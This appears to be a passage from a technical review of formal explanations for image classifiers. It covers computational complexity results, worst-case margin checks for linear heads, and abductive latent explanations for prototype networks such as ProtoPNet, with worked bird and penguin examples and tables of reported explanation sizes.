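So far, each check has counted as one step. For a neural network, that step is a search for a counterexample, an input that agrees with $v$ on the chosen features but gets a different class. Anyone can confirm a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but finding one can be much harder. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, note that such problems are generally NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). Deletion requires one potentially very slow search per feature, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would require 50,176 searches if each pixel is a feature.

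Izza and colleagues list several other models for which finding one abductive explanation takes only polynomial time, including decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers (which treat features as independent) and monotonic classifiers. In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the predicted class, so it is enough to try the free features at their lowest and highest values. Random forests and other tree ensembles are hard to explain in theory, but solvers often handle them well in practice. Izza and colleagues say that the approach doesn't scale to neural networks.

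Finding the smallest explanation is harder still. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) analyses how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient set of at most a given size exists. This takes polynomial time for a perceptron, which makes a yes-or-no decision from one weighted sum. The problem is NP-complete for decision trees, although people usually consider them easy to understand. For neural networks with hidden layers, it is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, which *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes as the class of problems an NP search could solve if it could confirm in a single step that no counterexample exists. In effect, one search looks for a set, and another has to rule out every counterexample to it.

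Contrastive explanations avoid the second search, because a single altered input proves that a set works. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarise earlier results showing that the smallest one takes polynomial time for decision trees and is NP-hard for neural networks. (NP-hard means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.)

Accepting a sufficient set that is only close to the smallest doesn't make the search much easier in the worst case. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) collects results on sets that only have to be sufficient with a given probability. For both neural networks and decision trees with $d$ features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha > 0$. With 10,000 features and $\alpha = 0.1$, that factor is about 4,000. These are all worst-case results, and the experiments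 with tree ensembles show that typical cases can be far easier.

### Accepting less than certainty

A sufficient set has to withstand every allowed combination of the other features, however unlikely, which can make it very large. A probabilistic abductive explanation relaxes this requirement. It fixes the features in $X$, draws the others at random and requires the original prediction with probability at least $\delta$:

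$$\Pr_x\big(M(x) = k \mid x_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \in X\big) \ge \delta$$

As before, the set must contain no unnecessary features. In an example from Izza and colleagues, a small decision tree has three features, and two of them form an abductive explanation. Holding only one of those two fixed preserves the prediction for 15 of the 16 combinations of the other features' values, or 93.75%. One feature is therefore enough when $\delta = 0.93$. This calculation treats all combinations as equally likely, but combinations of concepts in real photographs rarely are.

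The sets get smaller, but finding them gets harder because the probability isn't monotone, meaning that fixing another concept can lower it. Take the rule "(A and B) or C" again, with an input that has A and C but not B. The answer is "yes" for five of the eight combinations, or 62.5%. Fixing B as absent lowers this to 50%, because the answer then depends only on C. So with $\delta = 0.6$, the empty set qualifies but {B} doesn't.

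This breaks the deletion method. If it tries C first, it keeps C, because A and B alone give only 50%. It then drops A and B and returns {C}, although the empty set would have been enough. A second pass would correct this case, but in general repeated passes only ensure that no single feature can be removed, and removing two together might still be possible. Izza and colleagues call a set locally minimal if no single feature can be removed from it, and show that finding one takes polynomial time for decision trees. In their experiments, locally minimal sets rarely contained a smaller qualifying set.

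Bassan and colleagues note that, even for decision trees, guaranteeing subset-minimality is NP-hard for probabilistic explanations but takes polynomial time for explanations that must hold with certainty. To find the smallest probabilistic set, a solver has to compare sets by how many inputs keep the prediction, and searching for a single counterexample is no longer enough.

Bassan and colleagues' own results (ICLR 2026) concern global explanations, which cover the whole model. Under the strict definition, a global sufficient set must be sufficient for every input. Exactly one such set is subset-minimal, and it may contain nearly every feature. Under the probabilistic definition, the probability above only has to reach $\delta$ on average over all inputs.

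They prove that this average is monotone: it never falls when another feature is fixed, because doing so splits the inputs into smaller groups whose members are, on average, at least as likely to share a prediction. Deletion therefore works again. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, it finds a subset-minimal global explanation in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The same problem for a single prediction remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

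The gap in difficulty between global explanations and explanations of a single prediction is even greater when the goal is to find the smallest one. If the features are independent, a simple method that adds one feature at a time finds a global contrastive explanation that is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs in the dataset. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains just one input.

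These results make global explanations practical, but the guarantee applies only to the dataset. A concept that has a different score on every photograph is sufficient by itself under this definition, because no two photographs share a score. An analyst would have to round the scores first for the result to be meaningful. The ornithologist also can't use a global explanation to learn why the model called this particular bird a warbler.

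### From pixels to concepts

Soria and colleagues argue for moving formal explanations away from pixels because pixel explanations take a lot of computation to find and because pixels are the wrong level of description for a person. An abductive explanation made of pixels guarantees that the classifier will assign the same class to any image with the same values at those pixels. A person can check this condition without learning anything about the bird in the image. Canizales and colleagues raise the same two objections.

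Pixel explanations can sometimes be meaningful. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real 6, they found many contrastive explanations that consisted of a single pixel, often at the edge of the image. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier relied on this flaw. Finding the pattern required a heatmap of many explanations and a person who knew what the generator did.

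Some methods still use pixels but make the problem smaller. *Beyond L2* describes one that groups pixels into larger segments and another, VERIX, that lets the pixels that aren't held fixed vary only within a limited distance. VERIX can make explanations as small as the user likes, but only by shrinking the range over which they hold, because almost no pixels need to be fixed when the others can hardly change. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that, for classifiers of structured data such as graphs and strings, the choice of building blocks can determine whether a sufficient explanation exists at all.

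Moving to concepts can also reduce the computation needed to find an explanation. Soria and colleagues state the explanation as a condition on the latent representation, so the solver has to analyse only the head and not the encoder, which usually contains most of the network. If every latent representation that meets the condition leads to class $k$, then so does every photograph whose representation meets it. However, the explanation may be larger than necessary, because it must also hold for latent representations that no photograph produces.

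How much easier this makes the check depends on the head. If the head is linear, as in the method of Hoarau and colleagues, simple arithmetic replaces the solver. Canizales and colleagues use between 150 and 300 concepts, and each can be kept or erased, so there are still at least $2^{150}$ combinations. They assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original, so each check needs only one run of the head.

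An explanation that uses only the head isn't necessarily meaningful. If the concepts are single neurons, as in Hoarau and colleagues' work, a person may learn no more from a list of them than from a list of pixels.

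## Which concepts are enough when classes are scored by a weighted sum?

With a linear head, we can check whether a set of concepts is sufficient with one calculation per rival class. Each concept adds a term to the predicted class's lead over a rival, and that term doesn't depend on the other concepts. We can therefore hold the chosen concepts at their values, set every other concept to the end of its range that reduces the lead most, and check whether the lead is still positive. If it is, it will be positive for every other combination of those concepts' values too.

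The neck patch alone isn't sufficient for the toy bird classifier to predict warbler, because sparrow scores higher than warbler on a bird with the same patch but a fully striped wing and a fully curved beak.

### The worst-case margin

Hoarau and colleagues write this check as a formula in *OPTIMUS-Prime*. Suppose the head predicts class $c$ from the values $z_1, \dots, z_r$, all between 0 and 1. For a rival class $k$, let $\Delta_q^{(k)}$ be the weight of concept $q$ for class $c$ minus its weight for class $k$, and let $\delta^{(k)}$ be the difference between the two classes' constants. If $S$ is the set of fixed concepts, the worst-case margin is:

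$$\Gamma_k(S) = \delta^{(k)} + \sum_{q \in S} z_q \Delta_q^{(k)} + \sum_{q \notin S} \min\big(0, \Delta_q^{(k)}\big)$$

The last sum covers the free concepts, each set to the value that most reduces class $c$'s lead over the rival. This value is 0 for a concept that favours $c$, which then adds nothing, and 1 for a concept that favours the rival, which then subtracts its full weight difference. The set is sufficient exactly when $\Gamma_k(S) > 0$ for every rival $k$.

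Here is another made-up classifier that chooses between "warbler" and "sparrow". The difference between the constants is −0.5.

| Concept | Value | Weight difference | Contribution to the lead | Gain from fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow neck patch | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Striped wing | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Pale belly | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

On this photograph the warbler leads by a margin of −0.5 + 2.4 − 0.2 + 1.8 = 3.5. If no concept is fixed, the worst case has no patch, no pale belly and a fully striped wing, which gives a margin of −0.5 − 2 = −2.5. Fixing the patch replaces 0 with 2.4, fixing the stripes replaces −2 with −0.2, and fixing the belly replaces 0 with 1.8. Fixing only one concept leaves the worst-case margin negative, at best −0.1 with the patch. Fixing any two raises it to at least 1.1. The prediction therefore has three abductive explanations, one for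 each pair of concepts.

The striped-wing concept shows how this differs from a relevance score. Its contribution is slightly negative, but knowing that the wing is almost plain matters as much as knowing that the belly is pale, because a fully striped wing would have taken 2 points off the warbler's score.

### Two classes

When the predicted class has only one rival, finding the smallest sufficient set takes little more than sorting the concepts. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, proved this for linear classifiers with two classes and bounded features. Their method adds concepts in order of gain, largest first, until the worst-case margin is positive. *OPTIMUS-Prime* builds on their result.

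Choosing items whose total value reaches a target while keeping their total size as small as possible is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general. The problem is easy here because every concept adds the same amount, one, to the size of the explanation. No $k$ concepts can have a larger total gain than the $k$ with the largest gains, so if those fall short of the target, every other set of $k$ concepts does too. The running time for $n$ concepts is proportional to $n \log n$.

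Marques-Silva and colleagues use the same ordering to list all the abductive explanations. Their search goes down the sorted list and tries both including and leaving out each concept. It abandons a branch when the remaining gains can't reach the target, and records a set as soon as its total passes the target. Every recorded set is subset-minimal, because the last concept added has the smallest gain in the set and the total was too low without it. Removing any other concept would lower the total at least as much.

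Each new explanation can be found quickly, but an input can have very many. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their program on naive Bayes classifiers, whose scores become sums when their logarithms are taken. On 94,174 inputs from 37 datasets, the program found an average of about 29,000 explanations per input, with a limit of one million, and never took more than 12 seconds on an input.

They also show that an explanation need not fix exact values. A stronger neck patch can only raise the warbler's score relative to its rival's, so "at least 0.8" works as well as "exactly 0.8". One explanation in the example then becomes "neck patch at least 0.8 and striped wing at most 0.1". With several rivals, a one-sided limit is safe only if the concept's weight difference has the same sign against all of them.

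This reasoning depends more on the sum than on the weights. In a neural additive model, each feature passes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), because the features don't interact, it is possible to find a smallest sufficient set with a number of checks proportional to the number of features.

### Several rivals

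With more than two classes, no single order of concepts always works, because a concept may have a large gain against one rival and none against another. Suppose a class has two rivals, and the worst-case margin against each is −1.5 when no concept is fixed. The input has three concepts, each with value 1.

| Concept | Gain against rival 1 | Gain against rival 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
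| B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

C is sufficient alone, with a margin of 0.5 over both rival classes. A and B are sufficient together but not separately. If each concept is either present or absent, this head follows the rule "(A and B) or C" from the previous section.

Hoarau and colleagues use the deletion method from the previous section, with two greedy rules for choosing what to delete next:

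- LowGain deletes the concept with the smallest total gain over all rivals. It needs to sort the concepts only once.
- MaxMin deletes the concept whose removal leaves the narrowest margin as wide as possible. It recalculates the margins at every step, so its running time can grow with the square of the number of concepts.

In the example, both rules delete C first and end with {A, B}, although {C} is smaller.

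The definition of minimality in *OPTIMUS-Prime* is weaker than subset-minimality because it requires only that the set contain at least one concept whose removal would make it insufficient. {A, C} would qualify even though A is redundant, because A alone isn't sufficient. The proof for the deletion method establishes the stronger property that removing any concept from the final set makes it insufficient. Since gains are never negative, no smaller subset can be sufficient either. The slip in the definition therefore doesn't affect the sets that the method returns.

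To find the smallest set, Hoarau and colleagues formulate an integer program. A variable $s_q$ is 1 if concept $q$ is in the set and 0 if it isn't:

$$\min \sum_q s_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_k + \sum_q s_q\, g_q^{(k)} > 0 \ \text{ for every rival } k$$

Here $a_k$ is the worst-case margin with nothing fixed, and $g_q^{(k)}$ is the gain from fixing concept $q$. They call this program impractical when there are many features, and their experiments compare only ways of ordering the deletions.

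There is some evidence that the program is practical when there are few rivals. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, study two-class linear models that abstain when the score lies between two thresholds. A set that guarantees abstention has to keep the score above one threshold and below the other, which gives an integer program with two constraints, as many as for a classifier with two rivals. For images of handwritten 3s and 8s with 784 pixels, a standard solver took 167 milliseconds on average, though over only three images. A classifier with 1,000 classes would have 999 constraints. But the image experiment in *OPTIMUS-Prime* had three classes and 512 values, so an exact search might well have been feasible there.

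### How many values the guarantee needs

For that experiment, Hoarau and colleagues trained a network to tell cats, dogs and birds apart. Its encoder produces 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid, and a sigmoid function maps every value to between 0 and 1. After training, they froze the encoder, replaced the original head with a single linear layer, and trained that layer on the channel averages. They also tested the deletion rules on three standard datasets. The last three columns give the average size of the sufficient sets. The baseline deletes features in their original order.

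| Data | Classes | Values | MaxMin | LowGain | Original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Wine | 3 | 13 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| Digits | 10 | 64 | 29.7 | 30.1 | 37.6 |
| Cats, dogs and birds | 3 | 512 | 353.8 | 372.0 | 434.4 |

On the photographs, MaxMin took 331 milliseconds per explanation, LowGain took 6 and the baseline took 5. These times are short enough, but the explanations are too large. Even the best rule kept 69% of the values, and the baseline kept 85%. The sets tend to grow with the number of classes. On artificial data with 64 values, MaxMin kept 46 of them with 4 classes and 54 with 12, the largest number of classes tested.

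A better search would probably shorten the sets, but perhaps not enough. Fernandes and Rocha computed provably smallest sets for the 3s and 8s that their model did classify, and these still averaged 253 of the 784 pixels. An older method, which guarantees only that no pixel can be removed from the set, needed 361. On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest sets averaged 1.7 of 30 features, so the size of the sets depends heavily on how the model distributes its weights.

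*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows how far the worst case can be from the typical one. Its example model has 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the answer is "yes" if the total is at least 1,250. On an input with every feature present, a sufficient set must contain the first feature and at least 250 others. But if we fix only the first feature and toss a fair coin for each of the rest, the answer is still "yes" with probability above 0.999999.

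For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues can also find small probabilistic explanations efficiently, at least in theory. They order the features by how much each helps the prediction. Fixing features in that order never lowers the probability of keeping the class, so the method can find the cutoff by binary search, estimating each probability from random inputs. The result is the smallest set for a probability close to the requested one. They acknowledge that the method already takes a lot of computation for 500 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and at most a 3% chance of failure, where their formula requires more than 100 million random inputs per step. The guarantee on size also assumes that the free features are independent and equally likely to take either value.

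Duplicate neurons may also make the sets larger. Hoarau and colleagues observed that several neurons can encode the same concept, though they call this redundancy harmless in practice. Suppose two neurons respond to the neck patch and share its weight. In real photographs their activations rise and fall together, but in the worst case one can drop to 0 while the other stays high. The guarantee may then require fixing both neurons, whereas fixing a single neuron with the full weight would have been enough.

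### Why the values need limits

The worst case exists only if every free value has a limit in the harmful direction. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 but has no upper limit. If a free neuron raises a rival class's score more than the predicted class's, its value could increase until the rival has the higher score. The sufficient set would therefore have to include every neuron that does this for any rival, which could be nearly all of the neurons when there are many classes.

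This is why Hoarau and colleagues put a sigmoid at the end of the encoder. They concede that this restriction may be too severe in practice, and they don't report the classifier's accuracy, so the sigmoid's effect on it is unknown. They suggest an alternative, which is to keep the unbounded function and estimate the limits from a sample of inputs. The guarantee would then be statistical, because a new photograph could fall outside the estimated limits.

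### From neurons to a heatmap

A list of 354 unnamed neurons means little to a person, so Hoarau and colleagues turn it into a heatmap over the photograph. For each neuron in the set, they compute how much every pixel contributed to its value, using one of two existing methods. Integrated gradients changes a black image gradually into the photograph and averages the neuron's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the two images and traces the differences back in a single pass. The importance of pixel $i$ in the final heatmap is a weighted sum:

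$$H_i = \sum_{q \in S} w_q^{(c)} H_i^{(q)}$$

where $H_i^{(q)}$ is the pixel's importance for neuron $q$, and $w_q^{(c)}$ is the neuron's weight for the predicted class.

The proof covers the neurons' values but not the heatmap. Changing the pixels outside the highlighted area could change the neurons' values, and with them the prediction. The heatmap also uses only the predicted class's weights, while the proof depends on the differences between those weights and each other class's weights.

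Absent concepts can also be hard to see in a heatmap. In the warbler example, the striped wing can belong to a sufficient set because it is almost absent. With integrated gradients, the pixel scores for a neuron add up to the difference between its values on the photograph and on the black image. If both values are close to zero, the positive and negative scores cancel and may all be tiny, so the heatmap may barely show a concept that the guarantee depends on.

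Hoarau and colleagues also subtract the heatmap for the chosen set from the one for all neurons and label the difference "unnecessary concepts". But they point out that the set depends on the order of deletion. In the warbler example, any one of the three concepts could be left out, so each would be "unnecessary" in one explanation and needed in the other two. They support the heatmaps only with example pictures, and don't test whether the highlighted pixels preserve the prediction or whether the heatmaps help people.

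### Named concepts

The calculation doesn't depend on the values coming from unnamed neurons, so it should also work for a concept bottleneck model with a linear head, as long as the concept values have known limits, as probabilities do. This is an inference from the formula, since Hoarau and colleagues didn't test such a model. They avoided bottlenecks because these need concept labels during training. With named concepts, an ornithologist could read the explanation without the heatmap.

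The check would take little computation even for a head as large as the one Koh and colleagues used for birds. With 112 concepts and 199 rival classes, testing one set takes about 22,000 additions. The sets might be too long to read, though, because each one has to guarantee the lead over all 199 rivals at once.

*Explain via Any Concept* (2024) gets named concepts from a classifier trained without them. It rebuilds the trained linear head as a weighted sum over concepts that the user chooses, and measures each concept by how similar the image's representation is to the concept's text. The worst-case calculation would work here too, but its guarantee would apply to the rebuilt head, which may not match the original exactly. The analyst would also have to set limits for the similarities. If they are cosines, limits of −1 and 1 are always safe, but real photographs may cover a much narrower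 range. Wider limits may mean that a sufficient set needs more concepts.

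## How many prototypes does it take to guarantee a prediction?

The worst-case calculation for a linear head needs limits on the values that aren't fixed. OPTIMUS-Prime gets these limits by forcing every value to lie between 0 and 1. In a prototype network, geometry can supply tighter limits, because part of a photograph that closely resembles one prototype can't also closely resemble a very different one. Soria and colleagues use such limits to prove that a set of similarities guarantees a prediction.

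### How ProtoPNet scores a class

ProtoPNet scores each class with a weighted sum of prototype activations. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch, where a patch is one vector in the encoder's grid. To classify birds, *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) used a 7 by 7 grid and ten prototypes for each of 200 species, so the network compares 49 patches with 2,000 prototypes.

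Training has three stages. In the first, every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others, and the encoder learns to place patches near prototypes of the right species and away from the rest. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species, so that people can view the prototype as a picture. The third adjusts the head and pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, so that a species scores highly because the bird resembles it, not because the bird looks unlike other species.

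In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one of that species' prototypes matched the head with a similarity of 6.5, and another matched the wing with 4.4. Chen and colleagues compare the network to a scoring sheet for each class. The sheet lists the class's prototypes with their similarities and weights, and adds up the points.

### Two penguins with the same royal beak

Nobody reads 2,000 activations, so a common form of explanation shows only the few highest. Soria and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up classifier that separates emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. (The names are only for the reader's benefit.)

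| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the classifier predicts a royal penguin. The second scores 137 and 115, so it predicts an emperor. The royal beak has the highest activation in both, so "because it has a royal beak" fits both equally well. A scoring sheet for "royal" alone wouldn't help either, since it adds up to 115 both times and the difference is in the emperor's prototypes.

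To find how many activations guarantee "royal" for the first image, we start with the highest. If the royal beak has the highest activation, 8, every other activation lies between 0 and 8. In the worst case, the two emperor prototypes and the belly are at 8 and the crests are at 0. "Emperor" then scores 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 and "royal" scores 40 + 80 = 120, so "emperor" leads by 96 points.

Adding the second-highest activation, the neck patch at 3, limits the remaining three to at most 3 each. In the worst case, "emperor" scores 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and "royal" scores 15 + 80 = 95. "Emperor" is therefore at least 14 points behind, so two prototypes are enough.

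The second prototype helps mainly by lowering the upper limit on the others. If we fixed the neck patch at 3 but still let the others go up to 8, the emperor could lead by 46. The statement "the royal beak is at 8 and nothing else is above 3" would be enough to guarantee the prediction, even though it names only one prototype.

### Abductive Latent Explanations

Soria and colleagues call a sufficient set of this kind an Abductive Latent Explanation. Let $f$ be the encoder, $v$ the photograph, $c$ its predicted class and $\kappa$ the whole classifier. The explanation is a set $\mathcal{E}$ of facts about the latent representation of $v$, such as "the royal beak's activation is 8". These facts impose a condition $\phi_{\mathcal{E}}$, and the explanation is correct if

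$$\forall x:\ \phi_{\mathcal{E}}(f(x), f(v)) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

In words, every image whose latent representation meets the condition gets the same class as $v$.

The condition includes any limits the facts imply for the other activations. This is the main difference from the sufficient sets in the previous section, where a free value could be anything in its range no matter how many concepts were fixed. Soria and colleagues derive the limits in three ways.

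In **top-k order**, the explanation lists the $k$ highest activations, as in the penguin example. Every other activation lies between 0 and the lowest listed one.

In the **triangle inequality** method, each fact gives the distance between one patch and one prototype. The distances between prototypes are known in advance. If a patch is 2 away from prototype A, and A is 5 away from prototype B, the patch must be between 3 and 7 away from B. By ProtoPNet's formula, a distance of at least 3 limits the similarity to about 0.11, compared with about 9.2 for a perfect match if the small constant in the formula is 0.0001. When several distances are known for a patch, the method uses the tightest limits they give.

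An activation is a maximum over all patches, so one patch with no known distance could still match any prototype perfectly. *Beyond L2* (Soria et al.) therefore gives the minimum size as one pair per patch, which is 49 pairs for a 7 by 7 grid.

**Intersecting hyperspheres.** A patch at a known distance from a prototype lies on a sphere around it. (In a space with many dimensions, this is a hypersphere.) With two known distances, the patch lies where two spheres meet, and a smaller sphere can enclose that intersection. If the prototypes are $d$ apart and the patch is $r_1$ from one and $r_2$ from the other, the new radius is

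$$r_3 = \frac{2}{d}\sqrt{p(p-d)(p-r_1)(p-r_2)}, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}(d+r_1+r_2)$$

This is the height of the triangle formed by the two prototypes and the patch. Each additional distance gives another intersection, and the radius never grows.

Suppose A and B are 6 apart and the patch is 5 from each. The formula gives a sphere of radius 4 around the point halfway between them. How far can the patch be from a third prototype, C, that is 10 from that halfway point? The answer depends on C's direction:

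| Position of C | Triangle inequality | Hypersphere | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a right angle to the line through A and B | 5.4 to 15.4 | 6 to 14 | 6 to 14 |
| On the line through A and B | 8 to 12 | 6 to 14 | 10.8 |

Neither method always gives the tighter limits. In the second row, the two known distances determine the third exactly, but both methods give only a range for it.

### Building the set

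The algorithm checks a set without a solver. It uses the limits that the set implies for each activation to compute the worst-case margin from the previous section against each rival class.

For top-k explanations, the algorithm goes down the list of activations until the check succeeds. For pairs of patches and prototypes, it makes two passes. The forward pass adds pairs, closest first, until the set is sufficient. A variant alternates between patches so that none is left out. The backward pass tries to remove each pair and puts it back if the check fails. The number of search steps grows with the square of the explanation's length.

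One backward pass is enough under the triangle inequality because adding a distance never loosens a limit, but with hyperspheres it can. In the example with C on the line, the distance to A alone shows that the patch is between 8 and 18 from C. Adding the distance to B changes this range to between 6 and 14, so the lower limit loosens even though the sphere gets smaller. Soria and colleagues assume for all their methods that a pair needed in a larger set stays necessary as the set shrinks. Their formula for hyperspheres doesn't guarantee this, so a pair kept early in the backward pass may be redundant by the end.

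### How large the sets are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, with ten prototypes per class. For every collection except CIFAR-10, they used only five random images per class to compute the explanations made of pairs. The table gives average explanation sizes separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

| Data | Prototypes | Top-k, correct | Top-k, incorrect | Possible pairs | Triangle, correct | Triangle, incorrect |
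|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 8.8 | – | 1,600 | 6.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 100 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 868 | 941 | 1,000 | 277 | 394 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 194 | 526 | 16,320 | 395 | 974 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 68 | 123 | 18,130 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 141 | 96,040 | 992 | 31,634 |
| CUB birds | 2,000 | 217 | 352 | 98,000 | 671 | 98,000 |

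Bird images needed 239 prototypes on average under top-k. The overall average was above ten on every collection except MNIST, and Soria and colleagues conclude from this that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading for these networks. Averages alone don't establish this, because many correctly classified cars may have needed fewer than ten prototypes even though their average was 12.3. The claim has better support for birds. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, an earlier workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), reports that ten prototypes were never enough for a bird classifier with 68% accuracy, which needed 427 on average.

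The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one entry in a top-k list limits a prototype's similarity on all 49 patches, while a pair concerns only one patch. Soria and colleagues therefore also multiply the top-k sizes by the number of patches. This way, the 217 prototypes for correctly classified birds count as about 10,600 facts, compared with 671 under the triangle inequality. For correctly classified cars, the top-k count remains smaller, at about 600 compared with 992.

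Guaranteeing the prediction took all 98,000 pairs for misclassified birds, and also took every pair for misclassified pets. The paper's text reports the same for flowers, but its results table gives an average of 974 pairs out of 16,320. The MNIST figure of 6.2 is also hard to explain, since a 4 by 4 grid should require at least 16 pairs.

Soria and colleagues suggest that the size of an explanation could indicate how uncertain the model is. A likely reason is that when the model misclassifies an image, the predicted class tends to have only a small lead over the runner-up, and a small lead guarantees the prediction only if the limits on the activations are very tight. But you can read the lead directly from the logits without building an explanation, and Soria and colleagues don't test whether explanation size predicts errors better than the lead does.

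The hypersphere method produced larger sets than the triangle inequality did on the three collections where it finished. Correct predictions needed 8.9 pairs on CIFAR-10, 574 on CIFAR-100 and 675 on MNIST. The method exceeded a two-day time limit on the other four collections.

It did finish on three of those four in the follow-up, *Beyond L2*, with newly trained networks. The table gives average sizes for ProtoPNet, with the time per explanation in brackets.

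| Data | Top-k | Triangle | Hypersphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 199 (0.3 s) | 5,273 (60 s) | 675 (12 s) |
| Pets | 99 (0.1 s) | 7,869 (106 s) | 733 (3 s) |
| Birds | 314 (1 s) | 1,950 (214 s) | 1,349 (2,447 s) |

The hypersphere sets were smaller this time. Set sizes varied greatly between photographs, and for the birds the standard deviation was about three times the mean with both methods.

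### Minimal under which limits?

An explanation is subset-minimal only if, whenever pairs are removed from it, some image meets the remaining condition but is classified differently. The algorithm never looks for such an image. It keeps a pair whenever the limits without that pair are too loose to prove the prediction, even though the prediction might still be guaranteed.

The example with C on the line shows how this can happen. Suppose the prediction is safe as long as the patch is at least 9 from C. The distances to A and B are enough to guarantee this, because they imply a distance of 10.8. But the triangle inequality proves only that the distance is at least 8, and the hypersphere only that it is at least 6. Both methods would therefore add another pair, and nothing would lead the backward pass to remove it. Soria and colleagues also sometimes widen the limits to allow for errors in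 the distances standard software computes, which can make the sets even larger.

This is a general problem for formal explanations. *VeriX* (2022) notes that explanations are still correct when the checker sometimes fails to reach an answer, but they may be larger than necessary. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) give an example with nine features in which the standard method returns three. For one of the three, the checker found an input that changes the prediction, but it ran out of time on the other two, so those may not be needed. They propose reporting the two kinds of feature separately. Labelling Soria and colleagues' pairs in a similar way would show which ones matter and which are included only because the limits are loose.

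The results in *Beyond L2* suggest a large effect. For pets, the average set had 7,869 pairs under the triangle inequality and 733 with hyperspheres. Both methods use the same kind of facts about the same network, and both produce sufficient sets. Most of the pairs in a typical triangle set were therefore unnecessary for a guarantee, although the smaller set may contain different pairs.

Top-k lists don't have this problem in the same form. When the check fails, there really is a combination of activations that fits the list and gives another class, though perhaps no image produces it. The algorithm finds the shortest list that works when prototypes are added in order of activation. But this order doesn't depend on the weights, so the algorithm still adds a prototype with the same weight for every class if its activation is high enough.

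### The networks or the method?

Soria and colleagues write that the large size of the explanations is "not a limitation of our method but rather a key finding" about prototype networks, but they later list it as a current limitation of their approach. There is evidence for both readings.

The best evidence that the network matters comes from applying the same top-k rule to different designs, as Soria and colleagues do in *Beyond L2*:

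| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 | 83.9% |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 257 | 63 | 95 | 81.4% |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 | 86.8% |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 | 82.7% |

On birds, PIP-Net needed 18 prototypes to guarantee a prediction where ProtoPNet needed 314, with nearly the same accuracy. But no design was best on all three collections. On pets, PIP-Net needed more prototypes than any other design, while TesNet needed 4.4% of its prototypes.

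PIP-Net's design makes proofs easier in two ways. The similarities of each patch to all prototypes add up to 1, so if one of them is 0.9, the others must total 0.1. Its head also has no negative weights, and most of its weights are zero. A proof can start with the prototypes that have a nonzero weight for the predicted class, since these determine that class's score exactly. It can then add whichever prototype most reduces the maximum possible score of the strongest competing class. These proofs needed an average of 30 prototypes for pets and 103 for flowers, and took less than a tenth of a second.

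The workshop paper suggests that ProtoPNet does worse because its latent space can end up "disorganized", even though training is supposed to keep each class's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. If prototypes of different species lie close together, being near one doesn't rule out being near another, and no method of bounding distances can produce a small set.

The sizes also depend on choices that have little to do with how a network classifies. Soria and colleagues note that removing or merging prototypes after training, a common step which they skipped, would automatically shrink the explanations. Changing the bounding method shrank the sets for pets by a factor of ten, so the 671 pairs for a correctly classified bird may be far more than are needed to guarantee ProtoPNet's prediction. Soria and colleagues don't compute the smallest sufficient set for any of their networks.

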